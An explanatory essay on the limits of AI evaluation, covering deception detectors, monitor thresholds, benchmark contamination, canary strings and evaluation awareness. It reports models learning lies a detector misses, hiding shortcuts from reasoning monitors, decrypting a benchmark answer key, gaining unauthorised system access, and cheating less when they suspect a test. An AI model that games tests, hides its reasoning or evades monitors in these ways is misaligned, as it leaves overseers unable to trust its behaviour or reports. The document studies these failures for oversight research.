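Anthropic uses both kinds of evidence, along with expert opinion. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it listed expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and two uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. It also listed several automated evaluations for CB-1 and one for CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test among the CB-1 evaluations.

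Mythos 5 already counted as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic judged that it had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September 2026 it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

High scores on the Virology Capabilities Test can't settle whether a model has reached CB-2, because solving practical laboratory problems is different from replacing a leading scientist. There is no large answer key for scientific judgment. The decision on Mythos 5.1 depended mainly on human evaluations, possibly involving fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, one person's misjudgment can greatly affect the evidence.

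The threshold can also change. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic narrowed CB-2 from significant help with novel weapons to the replacement of scarce, world-leading expertise. Anthropic described the change in its system card as a clarification, but Mowshowitz argues that it makes the threshold harder to reach and so weakens the policy. Such a change can also make earlier evidence out of date, because an expert who found that a model gave significant help may never have considered whether it could replace a leading virologist.

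## Deception detectors and monitors that lack trusted examples

It is hard to build a gold set for deception. An expert who doubts an answer about virology can consult the literature or run the experiment, but there is no comparable way to check whether an AI model meant to deceive someone. Developers still want deception detectors because a model that hides its aims could behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

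Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the lack of trusted examples is the main obstacle to progress in this research. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
2. These must include strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Developers can measure simpler faults such as flattery and train them away, but a strategic deceiver might behave differently while they are measuring it.
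3. To label something strategic deception is to make a claim about what the model believed and what it wanted.
4. Researchers can't yet establish a language model's beliefs and goals with confidence, and existing examples of deception may have simpler explanations.
5. Nobody can therefore show, at present, that a detector works on strategic deception.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. People can infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because they know roughly what it wants. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. A chatbot also does little except produce text, so if it contradicts itself, there is usually no other action to show which statement it believes.

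Smith and colleagues treat a model as believing something to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. Labels are therefore possible in principle, but each one may need its own experiments, in which researchers vary the situation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model held that belief.

### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

One of Smith and colleagues' examples is a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely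 because the training was so narrow, but they would want to investigate before labelling it.

MASK, a benchmark for honesty, can label role-play as lying. In one item the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a security incident that only the agent knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, which MASK would label dishonest. But the reply also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a short story would, and an author who writes dialogue for a liar isn't deceiving anyone. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. The researchers acknowledge that asking about a prompt's realism may make a model notice that the prompt is artificial.

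A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Its later claims to be Qwen look like lies because it normally identifies itself as Gemini, but the prompt may have changed its belief about its own identity, in which case its answers were honest. The researchers found it very hard to make the model drop the claim, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters it played in MASK. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen.

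Such ambiguities can make a good detector look bad. Suppose 40 of 100 replies labelled deceptive are role-play. A perfect detector of deceptive intent would flag the other 60 and appear to miss 40% of cases. A detector that also flagged role-play could flag all 100 and score better.

### Detecting lies without judging intent

Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. Liars' Bench, a 2025 test set by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers lying instead of deception. A statement counts as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whatever the model's reason for saying it. Lies are also easier to elicit than strategic deception.

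One dataset from Kretschmar's team uses questions from WMDP, the weapons-related question set from the previous section, and tells the model that a correct answer will help the user build a biological weapon. If a model answers correctly without that statement and wrongly with it, the wrong answer counts as a lie. Smith and colleagues tried an early version on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user probably wouldn't reveal this, so Gemma may have been trying to refuse while obeying an instruction to reply with a single letter. Kretschmar's team has since toned down the prompt, and other models may respond differently.

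Gemma's wrong letter can still count as a lie under the Liars' Bench definition, because Gemma apparently knew it was wrong. The definition doesn't require identifying a goal, but it does require judging what the model believes, so it doesn't settle whether Gemini was lying when it claimed to be Qwen. It is also unclear whether a false line spoken by a fictional character counts as a lie. A model can also mislead by omission, without saying anything it believes to be false.

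### Implanted beliefs, real use and generalisation

Researchers can also implant a belief by writing many documents that treat an invented fact as true and training a model on them. If the model accepts the fact, they know what it believes and can label statements that contradict that belief. But they must first check whether the model accepted the fact, which requires the usual methods of establishing what a model believes. Earlier work that Smith and colleagues cite found that implanting a belief sometimes fails, especially when the fact is implausible.

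Models trained to lie also tend to admit it when asked, so a simple question is often enough to detect them. Researchers can train a model not to confess, but they then lose the easiest evidence that it believes something other than what it says. A partial solution is to use beliefs that affect more than what the model says about them. For example, a model may adapt its answers to a user's gender even though it was trained not to reveal which gender it thinks the user is.

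Studying AI agents as they do realistic work may offer better evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. An agent that reports running a test when its log shows no test has at least said something false. But real incidents have many possible causes, and current models may not engage in strategic deception in natural settings. Smith and colleagues still think it is useful to detect specific kinds of misconduct, even if the misconduct turns out to be a reflex.

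A detector trained on simple lies might happen to work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can test it without examples of such deception. A developer would want evidence that the detector works before doing something as disruptive as pausing a deployment because of its alarm.

### Labels from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, it is usually clear that the answer should be labeled deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing down their plans.

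Any deception the model doesn't write about gets labelled honest. A detector that reacts only to openly deceptive language would then score perfectly, and no one could tell from the test set what the detector had missed.

A training run at Google shows how such labels can become misleading. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

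According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to how often terms related to reward hacking appeared. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260, labels based on the reasoning would have recorded 888 at the start and about 801 at the end, an apparent fall of about 10%.

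The run was small, and no production model came from it. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Google could study shortcuts that the model didn't mention because they left signs in the solutions, but deception that a model doesn't mention may leave no comparable sign.

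Labels of this kind may become less reliable even if developers do not interfere with the reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar trend in pre-release tests of models.

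### When a lie detector helps to label training data

Developers could also use a detector to decide which training examples need expert attention, but the model may then learn to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with about 65,000 examples. Each example has a prompt that gives the model some facts, a user's question about one of them, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply. For example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

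A reply counts as deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the prompt, so the labels require no judgment about intent. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a lie detector on the model's internal activity, using trusted labels for 5% of the examples.
2. Run the detector on the remaining examples and send flagged replies to a simulated expert. A cheap labeller, who prefers lies that go unnoticed, judges the rest.
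3. Give a truthful reply a score of 1, a missed lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into choices between the two replies.
4. Train the model on those choices, without using the detector again.

The formula gives a missed lie a 73% chance of being preferred to the truth, and a flagged lie a 12% chance. (The 2025 paper gives the second figure as 5%, but 12% is what its scores imply.) If the detector's true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is t, the share of choices that favour the lie is

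0.12t + 0.73(1 − t)

A detector with a true-positive rate of 70% misses about 30% of lies, so most of the training labels favour honesty. The trained model can still end up lying almost every time.

| Training method | Detector's true-positive rate | Choices that favour the lie, by the formula | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
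| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the chatbot writes several replies to each prompt and a reward model scores them. If the reward model learns what the missed lies have in common, the chatbot can discover such lies and repeat them. Deception under GRPO rose sharply to over 85% once the detector's true-positive rate dropped below about 75%. DPO trains on fixed pairs of replies and never has the chatbot try out new ones. Its deception rate rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic true-positive rates.

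The result also depends on how far the model can move from its starting point during training. Developers limit this with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's replies become less like the starting model's. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of replies were lies that the detector missed, and at the weakest setting they all followed one stilted template. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

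GPT-4o classified the trained model's replies as deceptive or not, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Its mistakes could account for some of the 8% in the table, but not for the gap between 8% and 93%.

### Larger models and mismatched detectors

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models. When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend was robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

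When detectors caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labellers' preference for lies the detectors missed, which pushes a chatbot towards deception. But larger models were also less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and this outweighed the reward models' effect. Some deception could remain even with a perfect detector, because the simulated experts still prefer the lie in 12% of pairs.

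Hollinsworth's team also tried rejecting every flagged reply without asking an expert. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20%, about the same as with experts. This approach needed trusted labels only to train the detector, so the method relied entirely on that small set.

The detector worked less well when its training examples differed from the data it had to label. The team trained some detectors on MASK and others on 612 simple statements, half of them true. Models trained with these detectors were nearly as honest as those trained with the original, but the new detectors flagged many more truthful replies. For the Qwen models, a detector trained on MASK flagged over 30% of truthful replies when it caught 90% of lies.

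Performance also depended on which model had written the replies. A detector trained on other models' replies did poorly on those that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had written itself. When set to catch a high share of the deceptive replies, it also flagged more than half of the truthful ones.

A detector trained on MASK's role-play also caught lies in a different dataset, which is some evidence that detectors generalise. But the lies in both datasets are staged, and a reader could detect those in the second by comparing each reply with the prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a detector would work on a model that deceived on its own initiative about information only it had.

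### Setting a monitor's threshold

Monitors that watch AI systems in use also need thresholds. Developers choose a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably rare, then measure the detection rate, which is the share of known cases of misconduct that the monitor flags. Harmless examples are usually easy to collect, but known cases of misconduct are rare and often staged.

Even the harmless examples can be too few. Cundy and Gleave wanted false-positive rates as low as 0.01%, but set their thresholds on only about 300 examples. The strictest threshold they could choose gave no false alarms on those examples and caught 50% to 60% of lies. They estimate that a stricter threshold would have required thousands of examples.

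When positive examples are scarce, a monitor's detection rate is uncertain. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 staged cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 70% to 97%. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with GRPO, training with a detector near the bottom of that range could produce a model that lied most of the time, while training with one near the top could produce a mostly honest model.

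A threshold can also go out of date as the model changes. After the model was trained with the detector that caught 57% of lies, almost all its replies scored below the threshold, although 93% were lies. Many of these lies still scored well above the truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. The developer would need fresh labels, however, to know that the old threshold had failed.

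Adding more staged cases makes the estimated detection rate more precise, but it doesn't show that the cases resemble real misconduct. In a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, cited by Cundy and Gleave, detectors caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an illegal tip and may then lie to its manager. If the model treats this as role-play, the detection rate measures how well the detector recognises a character's lies. A model may also notice that a scenario is a test and behave differently than it would in real use.

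Monitors inside AI companies have the same limitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an outside summary, monitors caught over 80% of cases in artificial scenarios. The summary also counts 44 documented incidents of misalignment. Even if all 44 were suitable test cases, a detection rate of 80% measured on them would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

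### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how rare real cases can be. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

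Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but by the Wilson method, four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 51%. Anthropic also knew about these cases beforehand, so they could have influenced how it designed the search.

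The four incidents are not clear examples of deliberate misconduct either. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A monitor for unauthorised access should flag all four incidents, but it is much less clear whether a monitor for deceptive intent should.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

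Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe relies partly on monitoring. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment, but calls this only "somewhat likely" for hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere.

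*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, reports that the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". It also reports that monitoring covered about half of the text the company's internal agents processed, and that people reviewed about 50 agent runs a week. If one run in 1,000 involved misconduct and people chose the 50 at random, they would come across two or three cases a year, so collecting 100 positive examples would take decades.

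Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the report's public version also led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

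The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. METR did not change its conclusions. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, the argument for low risk will weaken as models improve. Developers will then need better evidence that their monitors work, including trusted examples of the misconduct the monitors are meant to catch.

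## Leaked and outdated tests: SWE-bench Verified and canary strings

Trusted examples are easier to collect for programming than for deception, because running code shows whether it works. But even a carefully checked set can lose its value. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of AI coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding faults that had been there from the start and signs that some of the tasks had been in models' training data.

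### How developers chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI wanted the set partly for safety. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks, had a category for model autonomy. The ability to complete software tasks alone was a key part of that category's Medium level. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the benchmark as one of several tests for that level.

The tasks came from SWE-bench (2023), a collection of resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests check whether the change works and doesn't break anything else. The original human fix is known as the gold patch, but a model only has to pass the tests, so the tests serve as the gold labels.

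Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other correct fixes. In one task, the code had to produce a warning whose exact wording doesn't appear in the issue. Contributors had settled on that wording while discussing the original fix.

OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 tasks:

1. OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 tasks themselves and used them to test prospective reviewers.
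2. Three reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions.
3. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question, or flagged another major problem.
4. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take over an hour, then added others at random to reach 500.

Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The original set had therefore understated what models could do, which is more dangerous in a test for risk than overstating it.

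### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Progress on the benchmark had slowed by early 2026, and the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

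| Result of the audit | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other major faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No major fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In another task, the original fix resolved three issues, but the description covers only one.

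The audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, and found faults in 59.4% of them. These 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set. The 362 tasks outside the audit probably include few with the same kind of fault, because o3 consistently passed their tests. Some of those tests may be too lenient, which an audit of failures wouldn't reveal. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the set was flawed, partly because three people had reviewed every task.

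These faults were present in 2024 but mattered more as models improved. When GPT-4o solved a third of the tasks, most of its failures were on sound tasks. A score of 80.9% leaves about 95 tasks unsolved, and as many as 82 of those could be faulty. If the faulty tasks are impossible without inside knowledge, the highest fair score is 83.6%.

Leaked answers raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is 6.2% of the set and about as much as scores had risen in the previous six months. One of these tasks requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software involved, had introduced the parameter around version 4.1. Unfair tests like this one give an advantage to models that have already seen the answer.

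To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. A judge rated how much each model revealed, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models recalled details of some tasks. A version of GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash described a fix when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but no count of such cases, so it isn't clear how many points leakage added to any model's score.

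Models could have learned the fixes without seeing the benchmark itself, because the issues and fixes were already public on GitHub. Each task's ID even contains the number of the original code change there. A model that remembers a fix has an advantage wherever it saw it, and keeping the benchmark's own files out of training data would not have kept out the fixes. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

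### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

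The high scores are surprising given so many faults. In the engineers' review, overly lenient tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. Another 25% or so had other faults, most of which should make correct solutions fail. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 5% of the tasks despite these other faults. It may have guessed the missing requirements or known them from training, or the engineers may have been too strict. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

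### How canary strings work

Benchmark developers often try to keep tests out of training data by adding a canary string, a unique marker, to the test files. AI companies can then search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the idea dates from 2022, when the developers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, put a long hexadecimal string in the task files. They also wanted people to include the string in discussions of the benchmark.

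Filtering out documents that contain a canary string takes little effort, and a company can do it without knowing the test questions. Many later benchmarks include the BIG-bench string in their own markers, so a filter for the original catches them too. But filtering is voluntary, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and, more recently, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all learned the string well enough to reproduce it.

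The canary string has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, so no model could produce it by chance. A model that outputs it without web access must have been trained on at least one document that contained it. With web access, a model can look the string up, as Llama 3.1 did when someone first tested it through Meta's website.

Reciting the canary string doesn't prove that a model saw the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. Reproducing the tests themselves is stronger evidence. According to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), the base version of GPT-4 reproduced large portions of the code for four of 19 BIG-bench tasks. OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of BIG-bench accidentally entered GPT-4's training data.

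A model's failure to recite the string proves even less. The string may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it, or the model may have learned to decline such requests. The training data may also have included copies of the questions without the string.

Google filters by the text of benchmark questions rather than by canary string, as Google's Dave Orr has confirmed. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this method is weaker, because it misses benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it catches questions whether or not the string is present, but said they would prefer to use both methods. Using both seems right, since each catches documents that the other misses.

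### Copies without the marker

A filter that searches for a canary string will miss a question that someone has copied, paraphrased or translated without the string, for example in a forum post. Searching for the question's exact wording catches verbatim copies but can still miss paraphrases and translations.

Such leaks are also hard to detect afterwards. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes a check that hides one of four answer options and asks the model to supply it. Contaminated and clean models did about equally badly, so the check could not separate them. The paper introduces another test that replaces the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. A model that understands the question should find this version easier, because the new options are off topic. A model that only remembers which answers were correct may not, because it has seen every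 option as a correct answer.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports similar difficulties with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Accuracy fell when the researchers reworded the questions, most sharply in the subjects where web searches had found the most leaked questions. In science and mathematics, models' behaviour suggested a level of memorisation about 38 percentage points higher than web searches did. Searching the web for copies of a test could therefore miss much of the problem.

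### BrowseComp and answers found during the test

A model can also obtain the answers while taking the test. BrowseComp measures how well AI agents find obscure facts on the web. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark as BrowseComp, and decrypted the answer key.

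Filtering training data can't stop a model from finding the answers during the test. OpenAI recommends password protection for published test sets, which stops web crawlers from collecting readable answers. But an agent that can search the web and run code may be able to find the file and a way to decrypt it. An automated scorer would then give a decrypted answer the same credit as one the agent had researched. Developers can keep the key offline, block the sites that host it, or check the records of how the agent reached its answers.

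### How much a canary test can detect

Canary tests are small fixed tests that developers rerun on every new model version. They are unrelated to canary strings, despite the similar name. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes a similar use of fixed tests for known risks, alongside monitoring and adversarial audits.

Small canary tests often miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is

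1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 2% of trials, a developer who runs 50 trials has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of seeing it at least once, and would miss it more than a third of the time.

| True rate of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 50 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

The judge's errors reduce these chances further. If the judge detects only 64% of true cases, as HarmBench's judge does on replies written as stories, the chance of catching a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time at least once in 50 trials falls from 64% to about 47%.

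The formula also assumes that every trial has the same independent chance of failure. Suppose a model always misbehaves on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. A fixed set of 50 random prompts has a 36% chance of containing none of the bad ones, and if it contains none, rerunning it will never reveal the problem. Repeated runs help only if the model's behaviour on the same prompt varies between runs.

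Detecting a change in how often a behaviour occurs takes many more trials than seeing the behaviour once. If the failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the expected number of failures in 50 trials rises from one to two, which could easily be chance. A developer would need about 1,140 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a standard significance test. A small canary test can catch frequent failures, such as a model that has started refusing most harmless requests, but a clean result is only weak evidence that rare failures are absent.

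### Private, refreshed and held-back sets

Keeping a test private reduces the risk of leaks but takes a lot of skilled work. For GDPval, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, which OpenAI calls "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". The screening for SWE-bench Verified gives some idea of the effort. Each of 1,699 tasks got three reviews, or 5,097 in all, which is about ten for every task in the final set. If each review took half an hour, a finished task would need about five hours of skilled work, not counting the time to write it.

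Keeping a test private also makes its errors harder for outsiders to find. Land and Bikel could audit seven reward-model benchmarks because the items were public. And running a private test on a model hosted by another company gives that company the questions.

Another option is to replace some items regularly. At ten reviews per finished task, replacing 35% of a 500-task set would take about 1,800 reviews each time. Generating questions automatically takes less work. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) presents FLAME, a system for this, and tests three leading models by asking them to reconstruct hidden answer options. The models succeeded much less often on FLAME's new questions than on existing benchmarks, which suggests less contamination. They still guessed some options correctly, perhaps because of patterns in the questions, so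 a correct guess isn't proof of a leak. New questions also need new gold answers, which someone has to check.

Refreshing a set makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 80% on the old items and 72% on the new ones, the old items may have leaked or the new ones may be harder. To find out which, a developer can test an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If it does equally well on both, the new items probably aren't harder.

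Developers can also publish half of a set and hold back the rest. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably seen some of it or been tuned to it. These are also the two explanations that remain open for the Skywork reward model. But small sets can reveal only large gaps. With 250 tasks in each half and scores around 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points. The held-back half also loses value if developers keep using its scores to decide what to change.

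### Recognising a test that hasn't leaked

A test can stop representing ordinary use even if no item has leaked, because a model may recognise an artificial scenario by its style. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

Even without training on alignment tests, models can start writing that their alignment is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks this in o3 during reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve capabilities. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote this rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, so o3 was not writing it everywhere.

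Later training can make the habit harder to see. In one test of whether a model will falsify records under pressure, reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between the end of capabilities training and o3's release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about being tested.

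Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a quick experiment with a task that tempts an agent to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers only one task.

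If a model did behave like this in general, a test could greatly understate how often it cheats. Suppose it cheats in 34% of runs when it takes the task to be real and in 7% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured rate would be 0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34%, or about 8%. In real use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 34%.

Safety tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose moved results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. A model that mistakes a safety test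 for a puzzle may break a rule because it thinks the test rewards clever workarounds. Gemini has sometimes reasoned this way, treating an artificial scenario as a hacking competition.

A count of how often a model recognises tests is therefore not enough to correct its scores. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

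Replacing the test items won't help if models can recognise the new ones as tests just as easily. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes another approach, which is to test models on real conversations as a complement to handwritten prompts. Real conversations are less likely to look like tests, but they have no gold labels.

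## How a few gold labels correct many cheap ones, and how their errors carry through

People can label a few hundred real conversations and have a judge score the rest. The labelled conversations show how often the judge is wrong, and a formula can then remove that error from the judge's overall score.

Without such a correction, even an accurate judge can give misleading totals. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on 93% of replies can still report a harm rate 7 percentage points too high or too low. The judge can also rank models backwards. Suppose several models are graded against a judge's own answers to some yes-or-no questions, and each model gets right every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. A model loses a point for each of those extra correct answers, so the best model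 comes last.

### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

The older of the two main corrections dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. Let h be the true share of harmful replies, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The share of replies that the judge flags, f, is then

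f = h × Se + (1 − h) × (1 − Sp)

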